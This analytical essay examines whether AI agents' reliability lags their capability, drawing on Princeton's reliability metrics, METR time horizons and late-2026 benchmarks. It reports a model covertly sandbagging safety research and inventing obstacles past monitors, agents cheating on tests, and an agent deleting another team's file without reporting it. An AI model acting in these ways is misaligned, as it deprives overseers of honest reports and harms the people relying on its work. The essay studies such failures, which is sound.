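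A reader commenting on *AI's Reliability Gap* points out that people are unreliable too, and that software companies cope by having other people test and review each programmer's work. The reader suggests that different AI models could write the specification, write the code, test it and review it, repeating the cycle faster than people can. The reader expects the result to be about as reliable as human work, but suspects that the computing still costs too much.

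This argument depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Suppose a model makes an error in 10% of its tasks and each checker catches 90% of errors. One checker would leave errors in 1% of tasks, and a second that misses errors independently of the first would reduce that to 0.1%. If the second checker misses the same errors as the first, the figure stays at 1%, and adding more checkers of the same kind won't lower it.

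The essay argues that capability and reliability are separate quantities, and that nobody should assume they improve at the same rate. Even if the two are closely correlated, a buyer might not be able to work out a model's reliability from its capability score, because two models with similar capability scores can differ much more in consistency, as on *Humanity's First Exam*.

Forecasters could test whether a separate reliability forecast adds anything. One group would predict a capability score, and the organizers would calculate a failure rate from it using the past relationship between the two. Another group would predict the failure rate directly. If the calculated rates turned out to be as accurate as the direct predictions, forecasters would have lost little by leaving reliability out.

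### Forecasts of danger need the ceiling

Leaving reliability out is reasonable for some purposes. Suppose a model gives an attacker a working method in one attempt out of 20. No company would use a model that unreliable to answer customers' questions. But an attacker who can try 60 times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, has a 95% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. This probability is pass@k with k = 60, and it is why people who study misuse want to know the most a model can do. Kapoor and Narayanan expect organizations to adopt AI slowly, but they acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt it.

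Some question writers clearly have such risks in mind. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* proposes a question about a danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others about whether companies will keep their safety commitments. In *What are some suggestions for questions to launch*, Metaculus' AI team asked for questions that would be useful to organizations working on AI safety and policy. A model's best performance also matters outside forecasting tournaments. *AI's Reliability Gap* points out that Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, uses each model's highest score on each one. This is a sensible way to study what models can do at their best, but it tends to overstate what an ordinary user gets.

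Reliability still matters for attacks that need many steps. If a plan has 1,000 steps, each with a 99% chance of success and no way to recover from a mistake, it will work about once in 23,000 attempts. *AI's Reliability Gap* uses similar reasoning to dismiss the idea that AI could take over the world. This dismissal goes too far, because a capable agent can notice and repair many of its mistakes, and some dangerous plans are short.

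Unreliability can also cause catastrophes. LEAP's panelists saw AI introducing errors into critical infrastructure as one of the most likely causes of a major disaster, so even a forecaster who cares only about catastrophes has reason to ask how often AI makes such errors.

Forecasters do not seem to choose the capability ceiling deliberately. If they did, they would use it for questions about misuse and ask about reliability elsewhere, which they have mostly not done. The researcher survey asked about folding laundry, and LEAP asked about AI companions and assisted working hours, but none of these questions covered failure rates.

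### From one performance to general competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) argues that when people see a machine do one task well, they assume it has the wider competence of a person who could do that task. He thinks this inference works only when we are judging people. If a stranger in a foreign city gives clear directions, for instance, it is sensible to ask the same person how to pay for the bus. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) gives the example of chess programs, which could beat any human player but couldn't explain to a student why a move was good.

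Brooks adds that people underestimate how long deployment takes. The United States began launching GPS satellites in 1978 and first used the system in war in 1991, but its armed forces did not generally accept it until the early 2000s. Someone who mistakes a demonstration for a nearly finished product will overlook those years of work and won't think to forecast how reliable the product will be at each stage.

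Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, reports a related argument by the defense analyst Mary Cummings. The American military spent 30 years testing and developing drones, whereas companies took generative AI from research to mass use with almost no testing. People who are used to aircraft and medicines may therefore wrongly assume that AI products on sale have passed similar tests.

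Raji and colleagues argue that the same assumption appears in policy debates, where even critics of AI tend to take for granted that it works. They cite a review that found few ethics guidelines raised the possibility that AI might not work as advertised. Auditors of hiring software usually check whether it selects enough people from each protected group, but rarely whether it picks good employees. People who fear that a machine will pursue its goals too well also assume that it can pursue them. Yet Michigan's MIDAS system falsely accused people of unemployment fraud in more than 20,000 cases, and New York's transit authority continued a facial recognition trial that had a reported error rate of 100%.

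Raji and colleagues note exceptions, including American rules for medical software and the European Union's draft AI Act, both of which addressed performance. The systems they use as examples are also old, and many were much simpler than current models. That makes the examples weaker evidence about today's technology, but they remain good evidence that people can spend years debating a system's ethics before checking whether it works.

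Brooks's own examples are dated too. In 2017, he pointed out that software could label a photograph of people playing Frisbee but couldn't say what shape a Frisbee is. Today's models can, but their scattered failures on *Humanity's First Exam* show that judging them as we would judge a person is still risky.

Respondents to the researcher survey predicted a long gap between automating all tasks and automating all occupations, which is some evidence that forecasters do not make this mistake, although the wording of the questions may explain much of the gap. An experiment would give a clearer answer if it showed one group a successful demonstration and another the results of 100 runs, then asked both to predict how often the system will fail in service. A large difference between the groups' predictions would support Brooks.

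### Slow diffusion and the case for fast progress

Leaving reliability out of a forecast matters most if reliability determines how soon people can use AI for important work. Narayanan and Kapoor think it often does. They distinguish four stages, each with its own pace: inventing AI methods, developing products, adopting those products, and diffusion, the wider process in which organizations, habits and laws change. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could master chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers spent more than two decades expanding their use in careful steps.

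Organizations take time to change as well. Factory owners gained little from electricity for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. They do not expect AI to stop improving, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that they expect slow effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly.

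Recent evidence from software partly supports them. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites a 2026 study by Demirer, Yang and Musolff of 100,000 developers, which found that AI agents increased coding activity by 180% but product releases by only 30%. The time needed to check the code could explain the difference, but so could a shortage of ideas worth releasing.

The strongest reply from those who expect fast progress is that AI can speed up the later stages too. A program can be run through thousands of automated tests overnight without endangering anyone, so software need not develop at the pace of self-driving cars. *Lab vs. Life* points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument assumes many other fields will follow the pattern of self-driving cars. AI might also improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would remove the outside obstacles, but they accept that they are more likely to be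 wrong if it happens. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) grants that reliability lags and that diffusion takes time, but objects to using these facts to play down how much change AI will bring.

Predictions of slow adoption have also failed. The AI 2025 survey, for example, underestimated the revenue of three leading developers by almost half. This shows that demand can grow much faster than forecasters expect, though revenue doesn't prove that customers rely on AI for important work.

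Narayanan and Kapoor's guide contains another example that supports their opponents' view, in which a product change quickly ended what had looked like a slow-changing habit. Nearly a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically.

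Forecasters could find out how much of the delay comes from unreliability by comparing tasks where AI is similarly capable but mistakes do different amounts of harm. If unreliability is the main cause, adoption should be much faster where mistakes do little harm or a computer can catch them, whereas if organizations are simply slow to change, adoption should be slow for all of these tasks.

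## How far does measured reliability lag behind capability?

Forecasters need to predict reliability separately if it lags behind capability. The most detailed evidence that it does comes from Princeton University, where Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, counting GPT-5.2 twice, with and without extended reasoning. In a summary for general readers, they conclude that models grew far more capable over two years but became "only slightly more reliable".

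An agent can be unreliable and still be improving quickly, so low reliability and slow improvement need separate evidence. The Princeton study provides good evidence that agents are unreliable, but weaker evidence that their reliability is improving slowly, because the latter finding depends heavily on how the researchers scored reliability.

### How the Princeton study worked

The agents attempted two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. In the second, taken from τ-bench, simulated airline customers ask the agent to change bookings or issue refunds, and a run succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors, such as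 wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

The researchers had each agent do every task five times under the same conditions, then changed the conditions. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They also made some tool calls fail and changed the format of the data, so that a departure at 14:00 might appear as 2:00 PM. After finishing a task, each agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

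From these runs the researchers calculated twelve metrics, each with a maximum of 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | All five runs succeed, or all five fail |
| | Choice of actions | Each run uses a similar mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | Each run takes its actions in a similar order |
| | Resources | Cost and time vary little between runs |
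| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats change |
| | Wording | Accuracy holds up when instructions are rephrased |
| Predictability | Calibration | Tasks with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Confidence is close to the outcome on each task |
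| Safety | Compliance | Few runs break a rule |
| | Harm severity | Broken rules do little damage |

None of these is reliability in the classical engineering sense, the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit general-purpose agents. Nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent should expect, or what its normal operating conditions are. A score of 0.8 therefore can't be converted into mistakes per thousand invoices, the figure an employer would want forecast.

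### What improved and what did not

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and even the newest ones did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but take them in a different order. Their use of computing resources also varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs.

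Most models coped well with tool failures and changed data formats. Rephrased instructions caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, although the latest models generally did a little better. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that a misreading does more damage on GAIA because an agent searching the web can start in the wrong direction and keep going, whereas an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from.

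The good results on tool failures may partly reflect an easy test. The published pseudocode makes a call fail 20% of the time, then retries it automatically up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. After all three retries, 10.5% of the failures remain (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the experiments followed the pseudocode, an agent encountered a lasting failure in about 2% of its calls.

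Calibration improved noticeably but unevenly. Anthropic's Claude models improved the most, and every agent was still overconfident on the airline tasks. On GAIA, only Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

Discrimination is the chance that an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. It generally improved on the airline tasks, though most models' confidence was still almost useless for identifying failed runs. On GAIA it did not improve noticeably, and in some of the most recent models it got worse. A manager using one of those models might know that about 15% of its answers are wrong but have little idea which ones to check.

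The decline on GAIA may have a fairly benign explanation. Agents can correct the mistakes they notice before finishing, so the errors that remain are the ones they missed. As agents get better at checking their own work, their confidence could become a worse guide to those remaining errors. Testers could examine this by asking old and new models to rate the same finished answers. If the new models rated them more accurately, the decline would mostly be a side effect of self-correction.

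Safety improved most clearly. The recent leading models broke far fewer rules on the airline tasks than older ones did, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. However, GPT-4o identified the violations, and an old model may miss subtle ones by newer models, which would exaggerate the improvement. Britain's AI Security Institute also used an automated judge to study cheating by AI models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the judge may have missed some cases.

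### A consistency score that rewards failure

The headline finding about consistency depends on a simple formula. If an agent succeeds in a share p̂ of its five runs at a task, the variance of its outcomes is p̂(1 − p̂), which can't exceed 0.25. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the task's score:

1 − p̂(1 − p̂)/0.25 = (2p̂ − 1)²

Outcome consistency is the average of this score over all tasks. (Readers found a mistake in the calculation as an earlier preprint stated it, and the conference version corrects it.)

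With five runs, a task can score only 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if one differs, or 0.04 if they split three to two. A single differing run therefore lowers a task's score by almost two thirds, and the average score across tasks stays fairly close to the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. For example, an overall score of 0.7 means that the runs all agreed on between 53% and 69% of tasks.

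The consistency score counts five failures as much as five successes. Rabanser and colleagues chose this deliberately to measure consistency separately from capability, but the formula doesn't fully separate them. If an agent has the same chance p of success on every task and its runs are independent, its expected score is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/5, where the second term comes from having only five runs.

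| Chance of success on every task | Expected outcome consistency | Chance that all five runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.85 | less than 0.1% |
| 20% | 0.49 | less than 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.20 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.49 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.85 | 77% |

If all tasks were equally hard for an agent, improving from 5% to 50% accuracy would make it far more useful but lower its consistency score from 0.85 to 0.20. Improving further to 95% would bring the score back to 0.85. In practice, some tasks are easier for an agent than others, which raises the score and weakens this pattern, but accuracy still limits the range of possible scores. With five runs per task, an agent that is 95% accurate can't score below 0.84, while one that is 50% accurate can score anything from 0.04 to 1.

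A flat trend in outcome consistency could therefore be partly arithmetic, if the models moved from mostly failing to succeeding about half the time. The same arithmetic may help explain why small models seemed so consistent. Rabanser and colleagues explain some results on the hardest GAIA tasks similarly: models probably failed consistently because their accuracy was low. A fairer comparison would use models of equal accuracy or count only the tasks on which every run succeeds, as pass^k does.

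The test settings also put some newer models at a disadvantage. The researchers set temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero where they could. This wasn't possible for the six reasoning models in the study, so they ran at their default settings. All six came out in December 2024 or later, while the four oldest models in the study all ran at zero. Customers would see the extra variation too, so it belongs in a description of the product, but it makes the comparison between old and new models less reliable.

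### The overall score

The claim that reliability has improved only slightly refers mainly to an overall score, the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The consistency score averages the consistency of outcomes, actions and resources, so outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the total. An agent whose outcome consistency rose from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would gain less than 0.06 overall. Varying the order of its actions could cancel some of that gain even if every customer got the right refund, though an auditor might care about the order.

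Robustness couldn't contribute much either, because most models were already near the maximum on two of its three metrics. The researchers sensibly left safety out of the average, because an agent that behaved well 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average. But this also removed a dimension on which recent models had clearly improved.

The predictability component has the opposite problem, because it tends to rise with accuracy. It is 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's confidence ratings. For an agent that always reports 100% confidence, this equals its accuracy. If such an agent's accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, its predictability score would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, although its confidence ratings would be as uninformative as before.

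Because of these choices, the slow rise in the overall score is weak evidence that reliability in general improves slowly. The separate metrics are more informative, and Rabanser and colleagues recommend looking at the ones that matter for a particular use. For instance, a company that wants an agent for brainstorming may not want consistent outputs.

The narrow range of tasks also limits the results. With only 26 airline tasks, each one accounts for almost four percentage points of the success rate. If an agent always solved the same 21, its success rate on the wider population of similar tasks could plausibly be from about 65% to 95%. Comparisons between models are more precise, because every model did the same tasks. But the tasks were short, with time limits of five minutes for the airline and ten for GAIA, and the researchers used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model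 to its tools) for each set of tasks. The results are therefore little guide to the reliability of an agent that works for hours and whose earlier mistakes affect its later work.

Faulty test questions can also make an agent look unreliable. The agents' predictability was markedly better on the 26 good airline tasks than on the full set of 50. An agent looks overconfident if it solves a task, says it is confident, and is marked wrong because of an error in the answer key. Rephrasing a question can also change its difficulty. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a rewritten version names Paris. The rewritten question is easier, so it tests more than the effect of wording.

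### Four measurements from late 2026

The Princeton study predates the leading models at the end of 2026. Four other measurements cover those models or ones close to them, each for a different kind of failure.

Humanity's First Exam comes closest to the Princeton consistency test. Its strict score is the share of question families in which a model gets all 16 answers right (four variants, four tries each). The five best models averaged 85.8% on this score and about 97% on single tries. If their errors had been independent, they would have answered only about 61% of families without a mistake (0.97 to the sixteenth power). The errors were therefore concentrated in certain families, which helps users who can find out which ones they are.

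Both studies found that strong models don't always repeat their successes, but they seem to disagree about weaker models. On Humanity's First Exam, the models that did best on single tries were generally also the most consistent, whereas in the Princeton study small models often matched or beat large ones on consistency. Much of this difference could come from how the studies define consistency. Humanity's First Exam gives no credit to a model that gets a question wrong on all 16 tries, while the Princeton study gives a perfect score for outcome consistency to a model that fails a task on all five.

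Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures something closer to predictability. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm calculates how often it guessed instead of declining. The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, the firm's rates were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

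These rates are easy to misread because they leave out the questions a model answered correctly. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest would give wrong answers to 5% of all questions. One that answers only 40% correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest would give wrong answers to nearly 7%, despite its much lower guessing rate. The rate also differs slightly from Princeton's discrimination metric, because a model might be able to tell that it is unsure and guess anyway. Its developer could then reduce the errors by training it to decline more often.

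Cheating is a different problem, because an agent can know how to do a task properly and still take a forbidden shortcut. The security startup Gray Swan tests for this in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work, covering 11 environments with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. For example, one agent assigned to free up space in a shared file store deleted a file of about nine gigabytes that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

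Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for the related GPT-6.2 Sol, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Rates at the high end were 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The gap between 0.8% and 1.1% may be due to a few runs, but the gap between 1% and 50% is too large to be due to chance.

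Together, these measurements show that one kind of reliability is a poor guide to another. GPT-6.2 Astra was far more consistent than Claude Opus 5.5 on Humanity's First Exam and cheated less often, but it was more likely to guess when it lacked the answer to a factual question. On this evidence, a buyer might choose Astra to process refunds unattended but would have reason to hesitate before using it as a reference tool in a library.

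OpenAI found a failure in GPT-6 Astra that ordinary repeated testing would probably miss. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that staff saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research, without disclosing that its work was worse. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version.

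That is about 0.63 when expressed as a ratio, like the Princeton robustness scores. The comparison is loose, because telling a model that its work has a different purpose changes more than the wording. But it shows why a good score for robustness to typos and casual phrasing is limited reassurance. A model could also get a perfect consistency score by giving the same poor result on all five runs of a safety task. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behavior too.

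The company linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, and argued that for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would have been right. This matters for forecasting because more capability won't necessarily remove any objections a model has. Here the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, although OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

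### Slow improvement and outright decline

Only one of the four late-2026 measurements, OpenAI's, compares an older model with a newer one in a way that shows a trend. OpenAI found essentially no gap between safety and capabilities work in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the newer model was worse on this point. Humanity's First Exam has had only one round, and the guessing rates above cover four current models. Gray Swan's results include models of different ages, and Google's two Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models, so the difference may have more to do with the type of model than with its date.

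Most of the evidence about speed therefore comes from the Princeton study, and the measured speed depends on the scale used. Take a test like Humanity's First Exam that requires 16 correct answers in a row, and assume for simplicity that errors are independent.

| Accuracy on one try | Chance of 16 correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.002% |
| 75% | 1% |
| 97% | 61% |
| 98.5% | 79% |

Halving the error rate barely changes the strict score when accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, but adds 17 points to it when accuracy rises from 97% to 98.5%. Someone who compared accuracy with the strict score in percentage points could therefore conclude that reliability lags behind capability in one year and outpaces it in another, even though the relationship between them had not changed.

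Comparing failure rates avoids some of this trouble. A forecaster could measure how long each of two rates takes to halve: the single-try error rate and the share of question families with any mistake. If the second takes twice as long, reliability is improving more slowly than single-try accuracy in a way that matters to users. No published series yet covers enough recent models on the same strict test to give a dependable answer.

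Declines are more informative than slow gains, because changing the scale can change the apparent size of an improvement but can't turn a decline into one. Two of the findings are declines. Some recent models became worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on GAIA, and GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research, although its predecessor had not. Neither finding is conclusive, since self-correction might explain the first and the second concerns one company's models. Both are still better reasons to forecast reliability separately than the nearly flat trend in Princeton's overall score.

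## Can reliability be extrapolated from past progress?

Forecasters have several years of data on the length of task that AI agents complete with 50% or 80% success, and the trend has been fairly regular. Many employers need 99% or better, but no similar record exists at that level. Forecasters have to extrapolate from the lower success rates, and reasonable methods put 99% reliability anywhere from two to four years behind 50%.

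### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's horizons come from about 230 software tasks that take skilled people from seconds to many hours. A METR researcher gives examples in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. One of the easiest tasks is to pick the file most likely to contain a password, which takes a person a few seconds. One of the hardest is to repair a neural network after someone has scrambled its internal codes for words, which takes an engineer about eight hours.

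Each agent attempts each task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for long ones:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p, as in a March 2026 note by METR on its modelling assumptions:

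horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the part in brackets is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a tenth if β is 0.6. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 1. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.6.

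METR (2026) estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months from METR's November update and says GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

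Even so, extrapolating this trend has produced forecasts that were too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, and put the 80th percentile at around 40 hours. By March the forecast already looked far too conservative, as Cotra acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). A working week is about 40 hours, so the November result was near the top of Cotra's range, though METR had added longer tasks to its suite by then.

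### A constant chance of failure

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and its 50% horizon is its half-life:

horizon at p = h × log2(1/p)

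If an agent's risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Its 80% horizon would be 0.32 of its 50% horizon. METR measured a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a difference within the margin of error. This model makes sense if a long task is a chain of small ones and any failure ruins the whole. It fitted METR's early data about as well as the logistic curve did, with one fewer parameter.

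Ord has since abandoned the idea of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord relies on a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task. The best fit for every model in METR's data had a falling rate, so an agent that had survived the first hour seemed less likely to fail in the second.

This pattern could appear even if agents don't get steadier as they work. Suppose agents have a 50% chance of failing per hour on half of all tasks and a 1% chance on the other half. After a few hours, nearly all the attempts still going are on the easy tasks, so the average failure rate has dropped even though the rate on each task stayed constant. Ord (2025) mentions this possibility in a footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a logistic horizon curve with β of 1 or less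 could come entirely from such a mixture.

Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data on repeated runs of the same task, in which the horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 times shorter than the horizon for succeeding in a single run. If the failure rate were constant within each task, the horizon would be four times shorter, because four runs of a one-hour task carry the same risk as one run of a four-hour task. Under Zhao's model, the smaller factor implies that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, which is the opposite of Ord's revised view.

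But that inference requires the opening steps of a long task to be as easy as the same steps on their own, and Zhao found that they weren't. In one experiment with chains of arithmetic, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. The success rate of a second model, gpt-oss-20b, fell by 31.5 percentage points in a similar comparison of 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused much of the drop. These are small models doing artificial tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to leading agents, but the result is still a good reason not to calculate the reliability of a week's work by multiplying the success rates of separate days.

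### How far 99% trails 50%

Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is 40 hours. The formulas give very different estimates of the length of task it can complete 99% of the time, and of how many months will pass before the 99% horizon reaches 40 hours.

| Curve | 50% horizon divided by 99% horizon | Doublings needed | Lag in months | 99% horizon today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 69 | 6.1 | 26 | 35 minutes |
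| Logistic, β = 1 | 99 | 6.6 | 28.5 | 24 minutes |
| Logistic, β = 0.84 | 240 | 7.9 | 34 | 10 minutes |
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 2,100 | 11.0 | 47.5 | 1 minute |

For the constant failure rate, log2(1/0.99) is 0.0145, and its reciprocal is 69. Growing by a factor of 69 takes 6.1 doublings, or 26 months at 4.3 months per doubling. In the logistic curve, (1/0.99 − 1) is 1/99, which is raised to the power 1/β. With β at 0.6, that power is 1.67, and 99 raised to it is about 2,100.

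All of these lags depend on three assumptions: that horizons keep doubling every 4.3 months, that the slope stays the same as models improve, and that the curve still holds at 99%. The doubling time matters least. If it is 3.6 months, the range falls only from 26–47.5 months to 22–40. The slope matters far more, and METR's data on it come mostly from tasks that agents fail much more often than 1% of the time.

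Forecasts of when an agent will first have a 99% horizon of one hour depend heavily on the curve used. Starting from a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the wait is about three months under a constant failure rate and about two years under a logistic curve with β at 0.6. A forecaster who picked one curve and reported its answer with a narrow range would be badly overconfident. Ord reports that a third curve, the Weibull, puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic curve's estimate, a difference equivalent to about 19 months of progress, even though the two fit the data almost equally well. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

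### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why a 99% horizon is hard to measure accurately. It would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. The result would also be much more sensitive to the choice of method and to faulty tasks. If 1% of the tasks are impossible because of a scoring mistake, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%.

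METR is right not to use the logistic formula to estimate 99% horizons. The formula gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds and Claude Opus 4.6 one of about 20 seconds. At 50% success, Opus 4.6 can complete tasks 12 times as long as 3.7 Sonnet can, so it would be odd if the tasks it can complete reliably had become shorter.

METR's March note offers a likely explanation. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail them. Even a few such failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. To demonstrate this, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. On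 those figures, the 99% horizon would rise from about 20 seconds to roughly four to six minutes.

The note also tries many other reasonable curves. For recent models, these lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%, so part of the gap between the two horizons probably comes from the method. One variant caps the success rate at 99.5%, because people also fail perhaps one trivial task in 100 or 200. Under that cap, an agent has no 99.9% horizon, because its success rate is below 99.9% on tasks of every length.

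Other problems affect the tasks themselves. Dropping the public ones cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, mainly because the model did well on a handful of machine learning problems. The estimated lengths are noisy too, since only about 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The note considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice of curve. It dates from before METR's November update, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in the title that capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". (Some horizons are in dispute for another reason, which is that agents cheated on the tests.)

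METR nevertheless expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as METR (2026) points out, both figures come from the same two-parameter curve and so are not fully independent. Readers commenting on *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the faster trend, also noticed that the 80% horizon had grown more slowly than the 50% horizon in recent models, although noise in the newest 50% estimates might explain this.

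Some evidence in the March note favors METR's expectation. Of the curves tested, the one that best predicted results on unseen tasks gave every model the same slope. Its estimates for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.84 (the third row of the table). If all models share a slope, the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon and stays a fixed number of months behind it.

That would settle how fast the 99% horizon grows but not where it starts, and a forecaster needs both. Progress might also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Three of the table's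 four estimates of today's 99% horizon are in or just above the 2-to-30-minute range. If the 10-minute estimate is right, the 99% horizon could triple with little underlying improvement, and then its growth could slow.

### Comparing agents with people

A fixed standard of 99% may be the wrong one if people don't meet it either. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that agents should have to match human success rates at each task length. METR's human testers had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, shorter than the 137 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. But their success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, so they did better than GPT-5 on tasks longer than about four and a half hours. The essay defines a model's human-relative horizon as the task length at which humans overtake it, and finds that this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8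 months over the same period.

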